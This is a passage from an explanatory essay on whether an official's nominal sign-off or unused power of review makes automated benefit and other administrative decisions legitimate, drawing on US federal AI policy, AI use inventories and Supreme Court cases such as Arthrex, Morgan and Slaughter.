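# Whether nominal human review legitimises automated administrative decisions

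## What nominal human review is, and what it would have to legitimise

Public bodies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, who gets a patent and whose visa application fails. Often software or a subordinate produces the result, and an official then signs it or keeps a power to reverse it. In *nominal review*, a person has the formal power to change a decision but seldom or never examines it enough to do so. In *meaningful review*, a person has the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome, and uses them. The dispute is over whether nominal review makes the decision legitimately the official's own, and the answer depends a good deal on what "legitimately" means.

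In an invented example, a woman applies for a housing allowance. Software compares her income with the legal limit and proposes refusing her claim because it counts a single back payment of wages as monthly income. A clerk with two hundred files to clear that day approves the proposal eight seconds after opening it. The letter goes out under the name of the department head, to whom the legislature gave the power to grant or refuse the allowance. The head may reopen any case, but has never seen this one and in most years reopens none.

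The clerk's click is a *sign-off*, an approval without which the decision cannot take effect. Once signed off, the refusal is a *binding output*, a result that fixes someone's rights or duties unless somebody acts to change it. The department head is the *accountable official*, the person to whom the law assigns the decision and who answers for it to a legislature, a president or minister, or a court. Either could *override* the software, that is, change its result. The *override rate* is the share of outputs that the human reviewer changes, and the *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. These terms would also apply if a junior officer had drafted the same refusal with the same mistake.

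### Where a person can stand

People can enter such a process at four points, and an agency may use any combination of them.

| Where the person stands | What the person decides | What follows if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | How the income test works, and whether software may apply it | The software does not go into use |
| Approving each case before it takes effect | Whether this refusal goes out | The claim waits |
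| Reviewing afterwards, at discretion or on appeal | Whether a refusal already in force should stand | The refusal stands |
| Auditing the whole | Whether refusals as a group are right often enough, and for whom | The same mistakes go on |

Arguments about human review often run the second and third rows together. Under compulsory sign-off, a claim on which nobody acts stays undecided. Under discretionary later review, it stays refused. The two also go wrong in different ways. Sign-off decays into a reflex: there is a human act for every file, and on paper the record looks perfect. Later review decays through disuse, so that the power remains whole in law while thousands of refusals take effect that its holder never saw. A spokesman for the housing department, asked whether anyone looked at the claim, might reply that the head can reverse any decision. Asked whether the head decided it, he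 might reply that a person approves every case. Both replies are true, and each would fit the other question better. (The power at issue in *United States v. Arthrex*, the US Supreme Court's patent case of 2021, was of the later, discretionary kind.)

An appeal also differs from review at the official's discretion because the claimant has to start it. To do so, she must suspect that the refusal is wrong, and a letter that gives only "income above the limit" as the reason will not help her much.

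US federal policy addresses each of the four points. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, set the policy in Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. For the AI uses that matter most to people's rights or safety, OMB requires a named individual to sign to accept the risk, after an assessment that includes comments from a reviewer who took no part in the development. Agencies must also provide "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suited to the use, offer timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and monitor the system once it is running. They have no general duty to have a person approve each case. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act too quickly to wait for human approval, but it still expects the agency to determine who oversees the mechanism.

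In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) distinguish human involvement in a single public benefits decision from involvement across the life of a system. In a single decision, a person may keep or change a finished output, use the output as one tool in deciding, or only supply information and leave the final determination to the system. They prefer the wider approach, which includes benefit recipients as well as staff and starts before an agency has chosen to use AI. They concede that existing research does not settle which techniques work in benefits offices. Whatever the technique, they say reviewers need power to intervene, relevant information at the right moment, training, and time to analyse a result and overturn it, which is close to the definition of meaningful review.

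### What there is to check

How much a sign-off is worth depends partly on what the signer could have found out by looking, and that varies with the software.

Some software applies only rules that people wrote, such as refusing any claim where monthly income exceeds the limit. A reviewer can check the rule against the statute and the figures against the payslips. If the housing software works this way, a reviewer could find the back payment by looking at the payslips for a minute. Newer systems can be harder to check. Brookings says in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that administrators can trace an unexpected database result step by step but may struggle to explain or reproduce an AI system's suggestion to deny someone a benefit.

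A statistical score is a number computed from patterns in past cases, such as an 80 per cent probability that a claim is fraudulent. The clerk can check that the inputs are correct, and an auditor with enough old files can check how often claims with that score turned out to be fraudulent. Neither check establishes whether this particular claim is fraudulent, so a clerk who doubts the score has to find grounds for the doubt outside it.

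Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a summary of the file or a draft refusal with reasons. A reviewer can check each sentence against the document it rests on, but the stated reasons may not be what produced the recommendation, and someone who reads only the summary cannot see what it leaves out. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memorandum from the director of the US Office of Personnel Management, sets conditions for relying on such summaries. The output must identify the specific documents behind each determination, the deciding official must be able to open them, and the agency must check a sample of results for accuracy, taking the most care with those that would eliminate an applicant.

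Kupor also gives an unusually direct official account of when review is nominal. He starts from OMB's term *high-impact*, which covers any AI use whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that using AI output as a principal basis for adjudicating critical federal benefits is high-impact, and the label can apply with or without human oversight. Kupor says an agency can't escape the label just by adding a sign-off, because the test is "functional, not formal". If the official reads the underlying record and justifies the result from it, the official's judgment supplies the justification. If officials in practice ratify outputs without reading the record, the output remains a principal basis "notwithstanding the nominal review step". An official who restates the AI's reasons without checking them against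 the application also fails the test.

By that standard the clerk's eight-second review is nominal, but the consequence is modest. The agency must apply OMB's safeguards to the system or obtain a waiver. The memorandum does not make the individual decision void, and Kupor disclaims any intention to create enforceable rights. European and UK data protection law attaches heavier consequences to a related concept, the *solely automated decision*, which is one taken without meaningful human involvement.

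### Four senses of "legitimate"

A refusal can be legitimate in at least four senses, and the housing claim fares differently under each.

One is lawful authority, which means that whoever made the decision had the legal power to make it. If the legislature allowed the department head to delegate, and the head delegated to clerks of this grade, a clerk's sign-off may well be all that the law of authority requires, whether the review took eight seconds or eighty minutes.

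Answerability requires somebody who has to explain the decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. The signature partly meets this requirement because it provides a name, and a legislative committee can summon the department head and ask about the allowance. But neither the head nor the clerk could explain this refusal beyond reading out what was on the screen.

A decision should also be accurate and fair to the person, which means reaching the right result on the true facts after somebody has taken account of what she had to say. The sign-off contributes nothing to this. She was entitled to the allowance, and she still does not have it after the clerk's click.

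Finally, public acceptance is people's willingness to live under decisions made this way. A reviewer's signature may well increase it, but this may be because people assume the reviewer had read the file. Acceptance based on a false belief is a poor defence of the practice once people stop believing it.

A decision can also be correct without being lawful. Suppose the department corrects the back-payment error but lets the software send out decisions with no sign-off, although the statute requires an officer to decide. The claimant now gets the right answer from a process with no lawful authority. So a constitutional lawyer who holds that the official's power to intervene legitimises a decision, and a statistician who replies that officials hardly ever catch mistakes, may both be right, because they are using different senses of legitimacy. They really disagree only when one of them treats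 success in one sense as success in all four.

### How much of this the US government does

Nobody publishes a count of federal decisions that a person approved without reading, but agencies must list their uses of AI every year. OMB released the combined inventory for 2025 in April 2026. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), it contains 3,611 uses, and agencies labelled 445 of them, about one in eight, high-impact. GovExec reports a rise of 105 per cent from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings reports a rise of 69 per cent, which implies a starting figure of roughly 2,130. They also differ on the number of agencies (56 against 41), but both give 445 high-impact uses.

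A "use" in this inventory is a purpose to which an agency puts AI, so one entry may cover millions of decisions or none yet. Many entries are plans. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a private register rebuilt from OMB's file, lists 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 in pilot, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired. The remaining 338 are in none of these categories. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) probably includes them in its figure of 1,818 deployed or piloted uses, which is 338 higher than the register's total for those two categories.

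Benefits processing is a small part of the list, with 56 uses across the whole government by AI Analytics' count. The Social Security Administration reports 33 uses, nine of them high-impact, and Brookings finds that 17 of the 33 support service delivery or benefits processing. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, followed by Justice with 114 and Homeland Security with 55. But Veterans Affairs had only 90 high-impact uses in operation when it updated its own list in April, as the trade news site FedScoop reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

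The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report to the inventory. More important for benefits, OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that run only on human-written rules. If the housing software applies a fixed income test, it could be left out of the inventory however many applicants it refuses.

April's total of 445 high-impact uses reflects what agencies were then prepared to call high-impact. They placed a further 110 uses in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact but determined that these were not, often on the ground that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, called that test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told the same outlet that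 it is hard to tell when an output that informs a human has become the principal basis, and far easier to tell whether it played any part. In July 2026 Homeland Security withdrew the high-impact label from several uses, in one case without giving a reason, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

The inventory contains almost no information on the quality of human review. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every question put to agencies. For deployed high-impact uses, the questions cover testing, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process, but not how often a person changes an output or how long the person spends on it. Brookings also found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards. AI Analytics finds an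 established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 uses and no answer for 317, though some of those 317 were not yet deployed and so did not require an answer.

There are three main views of what nominal review can do for a decision. The first is that the power to review is enough, so a decision belongs to an official who could have changed it and is accountable for it, even if they never opened the file. The second is that a decision belongs to an official only if they actually weighed the case, so signing without reading the file leaves the decision with whatever or whoever produced the result. The third is that checking individual cases is the wrong safeguard, because people are bad at catching errors one file at a time, and that public bodies should instead put their effort into choosing, testing and auditing the system as a whole.

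## The view that the power to review is enough: appointment and removal of officers

On the view that the power to review is enough, the refusal in the housing example is the department head's own decision, because the head could have reopened it. People are often responsible for what they allow as well as for what they do. A newspaper editor who can strike out any article is responsible even for those she was too busy to read. An official who can reverse any decision is in much the same position. The official cannot claim that someone else had the final say, and anyone with a complaint knows where to take it.

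In 1790 Congress tried having senior officials make decisions themselves rather than review the decisions of others. It gave the granting of patents to a board of Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson, Secretary of War Henry Knox and Attorney General Edmund Randolph. They were about as accountable as officials can be, but Jefferson, who did most of the work, admitted that for lack of time he had given "undue & uninformed opinions on rights often valuable". Congress abandoned the experiment in 1793. Chief Justice John Roberts told the story in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Arthrex, Inc* (2021), the patent case on which the view now chiefly rests.

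On this view, trained subordinates should decide, and a senior official who answers to the public should keep the power to correct them. American constitutional lawyers have developed this idea in detail through the rules on appointing and dismissing federal officials. Those rules concern lawful authority and accountability, and have almost nothing to do with whether decisions are accurate. Roberts wrote that officers' power gets its "legitimacy and accountability to the public" from a chain of command down from the elected President.

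### Officers, inferior officers and employees

The Appointments Clause of the US Constitution recognises two ranks of officer. The President must nominate *principal officers*, such as the heads of departments, and the Senate must confirm them. Principal officers supervise *inferior officers*, and Congress may let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint inferior officers. Everyone else in federal service is an employee, and the Clause does not govern their hiring.

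An officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises "significant authority", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026). In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Commissioner of Pensions had called on a surgeon from time to time to examine pensioners. The Supreme Court held that the surgeon was not an officer because his work was occasional, even though it bore directly on people's benefits.

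The test of significant authority comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Members of Congress had chosen some of the commissioners of the Federal Election Commission. The Court held that a commission chosen this way could collect and publish information, as a congressional committee might, but could not make rules, bring enforcement suits or decide which candidates were eligible for public funds, because only properly appointed officers may do those things.

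The Court applied the test to special trial judges of the US Tax Court in *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991) and to administrative law judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018). The SEC's judges took testimony, ruled on evidence and could enforce orders to hand over documents, so they had nearly all the tools of a federal trial judge. Although the Commission could review any of their decisions, the Court held that they were officers, because an official can exercise significant authority without making the final decision.

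*Edmond v. United States* (1997) set the test for who is an inferior officer. The Secretary of Transportation had appointed civilian judges to the Coast Guard's criminal appeals court, and the question was whether the President should have nominated them. The Court said that an inferior officer must have a superior, and that higher rank alone does not make someone a superior. Officials whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed must direct and supervise the officer's work "at some level".

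The Coast Guard judges were subject to that supervision, though no single official exercised all of it. The Judge Advocate General, the service's chief lawyer, wrote their procedural rules and could remove them from judicial work without giving a reason, but could not interfere in a case. A higher military appeals court within the executive branch could reverse them. It reviewed questions of law afresh but had to accept findings of fact supported by some competent evidence. The Court emphasised that the judges could not make a final decision for the United States unless other executive officers permitted it, which a superior can do simply by leaving the decision alone.

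### The patent judges in *Arthrex*

Arthrex makes devices for orthopaedic surgery. In 2015 it obtained a patent on one that reattaches soft tissue to bone without a knot, and it soon accused Smith & Nephew and ArthroCare of infringing the patent. The dispute reached *inter partes review*, a trial-like procedure in which the Patent and Trademark Office reconsiders a patent it has granted. Three administrative patent judges found the patent invalid because an earlier application had anticipated the invention.

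The office had more than 200 of these judges, who sat in panels on its Patent Trial and Appeal Board. The Secretary of Commerce appointed them as inferior officers and could dismiss them only for a cause that would promote "the efficiency of the service". The Director of the office, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, set their pay, issued guidance and chose who sat on each case. But under the statute, only the Board could rehear its decisions. Once the judges had ruled against a patent and any court appeal had ended, the Director had to publish a certificate cancelling it, even if he thought the ruling wrong.

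Arthrex argued that officials with this much power were principal officers, whom the Secretary could not appoint. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, agreed in 2019. It tried to fix the problem by removing the judges' job protection so that the Secretary could dismiss them at will. None of the parties was satisfied with this remedy, and the case went to the Supreme Court.

Roberts, writing for five justices, also found a violation. He wrote that the Director "is the boss, except when it comes to the one thing" that made the judges officers, which was deciding whether an invention deserved a patent. The government replied that a determined Director could still get his way by picking sympathetic judges, calling off a review when he heard that an unwelcome ruling was coming, or adding members to a panel so that it would reverse itself. Roberts objected that a Director who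 worked in this way would steer the result without taking responsibility for it, and the parties would have neither impartial judges nor a decision that a politically accountable officer had openly made.

A superior with an open power of reversal must publicly either use it or leave it unused, and this is the most persuasive part of the case for the view. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with Roberts on this point, observed that under the old statute the Director and the President might often be "happy to wash their hands of these decisions".

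The justices divided differently on the remedy. Roberts, Samuel Alito, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett declined to enforce the rehearing rule against the Director, who may now review a Board decision and replace it with his own. Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan saw no violation, but they agreed that this was the right remedy if there was one, as JD Supra's *Federal Circuit Appeals from the PTAB* explains. That made seven votes for it. Gorsuch would have set aside the ruling against Arthrex and left Congress to choose among several possible fixes. Clarence Thomas would have left the scheme as it was. The Court sent the case to the Acting Director to decide whether to rehear it, rather than giving Arthrex a new hearing before new judges.

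### "Need not review every decision"

Near the end of his opinion, Roberts wrote that "the Director need not review every decision" of the Board. It is enough, in his view, that the Director has the discretion to do so. The Supreme Court concluded that this discretion keeps the President responsible for executive power and, through him, keeps that power accountable to the people.

Roberts's opinion bears directly on nominal review because it attached responsibility to holding the power of review. He set no minimum number of reviews, and he did not require the Director to read a summary of each ruling, give reasons for leaving it alone or know that it existed. Thomas noted in dissent that Arthrex had apparently never asked the Director for a rehearing, and nobody had shown that he would have granted one. The Court still sent the case back, because the violation was the Director's lack of power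 to review the ruling. If the lack of a power is a violation even when nobody would have used it, then granting the power can cure the violation even if nobody uses it.

The passage has limits. A Director who "need not review every decision" might still have to review some, and *Arthrex* did not involve a review power that had fallen wholly out of use. The Federal Circuit has since considered a fairly similar situation, in which the patent office refused to accept requests for *Director Review* (the name for the new power) of decisions on whether to open an inter partes review. According to RPX's *Excluding Institution Decisions from Director Review Is Not an Arthrex Violation*, the court found no constitutional fault because the statutes already gave the Director control over those decisions. So an official's power of review can be sufficient even if the official refuses to consider requests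 to use it.

Roberts complained in *Arthrex* that the patent judges had only a "nominal superior", but he meant a superior with no legal power to reverse them. A Director who has that power but never uses it is not a nominal superior in his sense, even though the Director's review is nominal.

In *Lucia*, the SEC judge's ruling became the agency's final decision if the Commission declined to review it. The Court suggested that the power to make decisions that might take effect without anyone's approval could be enough on its own to make someone an officer. In *Arthrex*, the Director's option to step in was enough to keep the decision within his responsibility. The same unreviewed ruling can therefore be both evidence of the subordinate's power and something the superior answers for, because two people can be responsible for one decision. But the superior's responsibility under *Arthrex* is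 no evidence that the superior decided anything. Even *ratification*, in which a properly appointed official later adopts an act that someone lacked the authority to do, requires an act of adoption, whereas under *Arthrex* the Director is responsible even if he does nothing.

### Blocking a decision before it takes effect

*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) concerned the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends measures such as health screenings and does not hear cases. Its role was purely advisory until the Affordable Care Act of 2010 obliged private insurers to cover certain recommended services at no cost to the patient. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints its members. The plaintiffs, who included an employer that provided health insurance, argued that people with this much influence had to be principal officers.

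The Court held that the Task Force members were inferior officers, and the Congressional Research Service identifies two grounds. The Secretary could dismiss the members at will. He could also review a recommendation and block it before it took effect, by delaying its effective date, asking the members to withdraw or amend it, or stopping it directly under his general powers of supervision. The power to block a recommendation was enough, without a power to compel one. The Court repeated that he "need not review every decision".

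Insurers have a better safeguard here than patent owners, since the Secretary can review a recommendation before it binds anyone. But doing nothing has the same result in both cases. If the Secretary lets a recommendation pass unread, it takes effect and the insurers must pay. The Court also did not say whether the power to block or the power to dismiss would have been enough without the other.

### Removal and *Trump v. Slaughter*

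Dismissal, unlike review, acts on the officer and leaves the decision in place. When the government argued in *Arthrex* that the Director could at least move a disappointing judge to other work, Roberts replied that this would not undo "the final decision already on the books". Similarly, a claimant still has no allowance after the examiner is dismissed for a bad refusal. The case for removal is that subordinates who can lose their posts have reason to follow instructions, and that a superior who can dismiss them has no excuse for their conduct.

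For most of a century the Court allowed Congress to limit this power in some agencies. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it upheld a law under which the President could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, only for cause. It reasoned that their work was closer to legislating and judging than to executing the law. Later cases narrowed the precedent. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that oversees company auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the President could dismiss its commissioners only for cause. The Court rejected this double protection, reasoning that "diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". In *Seila Law* (2020) it struck down for-cause protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

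*Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, and she sued (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution vests executive power in the President alone, so the officers who exercise it must answer to him, and he must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC exercises this power when it makes binding rules, brings suits and decides cases against private parties in-house. Roberts again connected control with accountability. In a passage quoted by the news programme Texas Standard, he wrote that subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal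 by him, and added, "Then, and only then, can they remain accountable to the President".

Read literally, "only then" seems inconsistent with *Arthrex*. In that 2021 case, the Court left the patent judges' job protection in place and relied on the Director's power to reverse their decisions. If officers are accountable only when they can be removed at will, that remedy was inadequate. The two cases can be reconciled by the officers' rank. FTC commissioners head their agency and have no superior except the President, so dismissal is his main control over them. Patent judges work under a Director who can reverse their rulings. A lawyer might offer this reconciliation, but the Court did not adopt it in *Slaughter*.

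The decision settles very little for lower-level adjudicators. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not explicitly address the President's power to dismiss inferior officers, and that its reasoning may also affect administrative law judges and the job protection of ordinary civil servants. Two older decisions, almost a century apart, had let Congress protect some inferior officers appointed by department heads against removal. The Court put off the question of bodies such as the Tax Court. Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", but Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that his examples were the ordinary federal courts and the Federal Reserve. Sotomayor asked in dissent what would happen to inferior officers and civil servants who exercise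 some executive power, and predicted "chaos" for the agencies and lower courts that have to work it out.

A broader power to remove officers could also make responsibility harder to see. An adjudicator who can be sacked over an unwelcome ruling has good reason to guess what her superior wants and rule that way. The superior then gets the result without reversing anything, and no document shows his part in it. That is close to the hidden influence that Roberts condemned in *Arthrex*. Anyone who holds the view because they want responsibility to be visible should therefore prefer a power to reverse decisions over a power to dismiss adjudicators.

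### Three questions for a benefits examiner

These cases depend on who can reverse a subordinate's decision, whether they can do so before it takes effect or only afterwards, and who can remove the subordinate. The table gives the answers for the main cases and for the housing example with a human examiner and no software.

| Who decides | Who can reverse | When | Who can remove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
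| Coast Guard appeals judges (*Edmond*) | A higher executive court, with deference on facts | On appeal | Judge Advocate General, from judicial work, without cause | Valid |
| Patent judges before *Arthrex* | Nobody in the executive branch outside the Board | Never | Secretary of Commerce, for cause | Invalid |
| Patent judges since *Arthrex* | The Director | After the ruling, before the patent is cancelled | Secretary of Commerce, for cause | Valid |
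| Preventive Services Task Force (*Braidwood*) | Secretary of Health and Human Services | Before the recommendation takes effect | The same Secretary, at will | Valid |
| Housing benefits examiner (invented) | The department head | After the refusal takes effect | The department head, for cause | Probably valid |

Suppose the allowance is a federal benefit and the President appointed the department head with the Senate's consent. An examiner with a permanent civil service post makes the same mistake as the software about the back payment and refuses the claim. She may not be an officer. Her position is continuing, unlike the pension surgeon's, and *Buckley* included decisions on eligibility for funds among the powers that only officers may exercise. But the Court has not defined the limits of that category, and an examiner who applies fixed statutory criteria may be doing only a ministerial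 task. She also does not hold hearings like those in *Lucia*. If she is only an employee, the Appointments Clause does not apply to her, but the three questions still show whether someone above her can answer for the refusal.

The examiner's position is close to that of a patent judge since 2021. The head can reverse her at any time and can dismiss her for cause. By the reasoning in *Arthrex*, the head is responsible for the refusal even if the head never reopens a case and the examiner spent only eight seconds on the file.

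The result would change if the statute made her decision final within the department and left the claimant only an appeal to the courts. The head could then truthfully claim to have no power to change the decision. In *Arthrex* the possibility of a court appeal did not help, since judges outside the executive branch cannot supervise executive officers on the President's behalf. It would also be a problem if only another examiner could reopen the case and nobody more senior could intervene. *Edmond* allows several layers of supervision, but at least one supervisor must be a Senate-confirmed official with real control over the work.

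Timing matters more to claimants than it has to the courts. A patent owner who loses before the Board keeps the patent until the appeals are over and the Director publishes the certificate, so a reversal can come before the patent is lost. The housing claimant goes without money from the first month. A later reversal may bring her the arrears, but it will not get back a flat she has lost in the meantime. The power to review a decision later therefore protects her much less than it protects the patent owner.

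(Whether the questions can even be asked when software takes the examiner's place depends on whether software can exercise delegated power at all.)

### Disputes over the test

*Arthrex* is narrower than its language about the chain of command suggests. Roberts said that the Court was not setting an exclusive test for who is an inferior officer and was not addressing supervision outside adjudication. He confined the holding to inter partes review and left aside the Board's other work, such as examining new patent applications. A benefits office therefore cannot simply cite the case for the rule that every official act belongs to whoever could have reversed it. One could reply that deciding a person's entitlement to money is adjudication even without a hearing, or that the Court used the same reasoning in *Braidwood* for a body that only makes recommendations. But the Court upheld the arrangement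 in *Braidwood*, so neither case establishes that officials outside adjudication must have a reviewer.

The Court adopted the test by five votes to four. Justice Thomas dissented in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021), and Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan joined him on the main question. He pointed out that the patent judges ranked below both the Director and the Secretary, and argued that the Director already had more control over them than the superiors in *Edmond* had over the Coast Guard judges. In his view, *Edmond* required courts to weigh every means of supervision together, and Roberts had reduced it to a single power. He also asked how far the requirement would extend, and whether a principal officer must approve a prosecutor's plea deal or an FBI agent's decision to use deadly force in an emergency. He cited patent laws of 1793 and 1836 under which arbitrators or examiners gave final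 decisions with no appeal to a senior executive officer.

Roberts answered the historical examples by saying that those arbitrators and examiners assembled to resolve a single issue and may not have held offices at all, whereas patent judges hold permanent posts. He also replied that indirect influence over the judges could not undo a ruling. His answer to the plea deal and the shooting is weaker. He noted that many decisions by inferior officers do not bind the executive branch, and he declined to go beyond adjudication. That keeps the hard cases out of the holding but does not explain why they differ, even though nobody can reverse a shooting.

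In a part of the dissent that no other justice joined, Thomas disputed the idea of accountability behind the test. He read the Appointments Clause as making the President and Senate answer for choosing a bad officer, not for that officer's particular decisions. On this reading, the housing department's leadership would answer for hiring a careless examiner but would not need the power to reverse her decisions. Thomas did not require even the power that Roberts did, which the Director might never use, so his argument gives no support to anyone who wants the official to look at the file.

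Roberts's historical premise, that review by the agency head is "the almost-universal model" of executive adjudication, has also drawn criticism. The law professors Rebecca Eisenberg and Nina Mendelson argue in *The Not-So-Standard Model* (2023) that such review is less of a norm than the Court supposed. Some of the evidence is in the opinion itself. The Board of Veterans' Appeals gives its department's final decision, and Roberts thought the boards that hear disputes over government and postal contracts were much like the patent board. But he noted that another executive tribunal reviews the veterans' decisions, and he considered the contract boards, which Congress set up in 2006, too young to prove a tradition. He could also point to the Administrative Procedure Act, which has always authorised agency heads to review such decisions, and to the government's concession at oral argument that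 review by principal officers "certainly is the norm".

The critics may well be right about the history, but their point concerns whether the power to review is *necessary*. If Congress has repeatedly let specialist boards make the final decision, then people have long accepted decisions that no political head could overturn, presumably because they trusted the boards' expertise or independence. Nominal review raises the separate question of whether the power is *sufficient*. Even if agency heads rarely have this power, one who does might be answerable for every decision left standing.

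The comparison with the newspaper editor is weakest as support for the claim that the power to review is enough. An editor can read the whole paper in a morning, but a department head cannot read two million refusals or rely on claimants to spot the mistakes. A head who has the power to reverse decisions can no longer say "I could not have changed it", but can still say "I had no way of knowing". Defenders can reply that ignorance on this scale is a choice, since the head could order samples, publish error rates or make it easier to ask for a case to be reopened, and a legislature can demand to know why none of this happened. That is a good reply, but it makes the head answerable for failing to find out about errors, which requires more of the head than *Arthrex* does.

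## How far courts look behind an official's signature

If the housing claimant goes to court because she suspects that nobody with authority read her file, the judge would have to decide whether the law required the signer to consider her case and, if so, what would prove that the signer had not. American courts have been fairly strict about requiring the signer to consider the case, at least where a statute provides for a hearing, but they have left claimants with very little they can use to prove that the signer failed to do so.

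### "The one who decides must hear"

The US rules on both points come from one dispute over livestock fees. In June 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that market agencies could charge at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The statute required a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the testimony, an Acting Secretary heard the oral argument, and the Secretary then signed an order in which he claimed "careful consideration of the entire record". The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument, and knew only what his staff had told him in private.

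In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that market agencies challenging an order by the Secretary of Agriculture were entitled to try to prove that he had not considered the evidence. The order was void if they had not received the hearing the statute required. The Secretary's own statement that he had considered the record could not settle the matter, because officials could then escape the statute "by mere assertion". Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Courts treated the Secretary's findings of fact as conclusive because they assumed that he had studied the evidence and drawn his conclusions from it, and that assumption failed if he had never considered it.

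Hughes used "hear" to mean consider and appraise. Examiners could still collect the evidence, subordinates could sift and analyse it, and the parties could argue in writing. Hughes also allowed for delegation. If the Acting Secretary had heard the argument, made the findings and issued the order himself, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could assign him the job. Instead, the Acting Secretary heard the argument but took no responsibility for the order, which the Secretary issued, allegedly without having heard any of the case.

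This decision comes closer than any other American decision to rejecting nominal review outright, but its scope is limited. Hughes relied on the statute rather than the Constitution, and he distinguished setting rates on the basis of evidence from "ordinary administration". A benefits claimant would first have to show that the statute governing her benefits promised this kind of hearing. The decision is consistent with *Arthrex*, because the patent judges in that case both heard and decided disputes, while the Director only supervised them.

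The rates dispute returned to the Supreme Court twice. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court held the order void because the agencies had still not received a full hearing. The main fault this time was that they had no fair chance to learn and answer the government's case. The Court also said that judges should not "probe the mental processes of the Secretary".

When a new order came before the Supreme Court in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the district court had let the agencies question the Secretary in person about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his subordinates. The record ran to 1,340 printed pages, with thousands more pages of exhibits. The Court found that he had handled it much as a judge would, but said that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". It reasoned that questioning a judge in this way would destroy judicial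 responsibility, and that administrators deserved the same respect. The Court's objection to the questioning did not affect the validity of the order, but it became the rule. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court added that where officials have made formal findings, a court may question them only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

Officials must still consider the evidence, but challengers normally can't question them about whether they did, which would be the most direct way of proving a breach. Hughes had compared the Secretary to a judge to impose this duty, and five years later the Court used the same comparison to protect the Secretary from questions about it. The comparison supports the duty better than the protection, because federal judges have life tenure and usually explain their decisions themselves, and neither is true of most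 officials who sign what others have prepared.

### Fifty decisions in a day

Without the official's testimony, a challenger has to overcome the *presumption of regularity*, under which courts assume that officials did their duty properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. The First Circuit's *Albathani v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2003) shows how far this kind of assumption can protect thin review from challenge.

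According to Judge Lynch's opinion for the court, Marwan Albathani, a Maronite Christian from Lebanon, sought asylum because he feared the militant group Hezbollah. An immigration judge did not believe important parts of his account and ordered his deportation. He appealed to the Board of Immigration Appeals, a body within the Justice Department. In April 2002 a single member upheld the order with one sentence: "The Board affirms, without opinion, the result of the decision below." The Board's rules allowed this only if the member determined that the result was correct, that any errors were harmless, and that the case either followed settled precedent or raised no substantial question. Those determinations require a real review, but the standard sentence doesn't show whether one took place.

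Groups supporting Albathani cited a Los Angeles Times article, *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*. It reported that the member who rejected his appeal had more than 50 decisions dated 31 October 2002, or about one every ten minutes over a nine-hour day. The First Circuit accepted that nobody could have reviewed the record of Albathani's hearing in ten minutes, but declined to infer "from these numbers alone" that the required review was not happening. It noted that courts with heavy caseloads also issue one-line rulings, and that evidence of "systemic violation" would make "a different case".

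The count had two weaknesses. It covered a day more than six months after Albathani lost his appeal, and the Justice Department told the Los Angeles Times that decisions bore the date they were mailed. But the paper also reported that, in private, Board members did not dispute that some of them were deciding as many as 50 cases a day. One-line rulings had risen from 9 per cent of decisions in February 2002 to 38 per cent in March, just after Attorney General John Ashcroft proposed a faster system. The Board rejected 86 per cent of appeals in October 2002, up from 59 per cent a year earlier. Ashcroft also planned to cut the Board from 23 members to 11, and had said the number of rulings each member produced would help determine who stayed.

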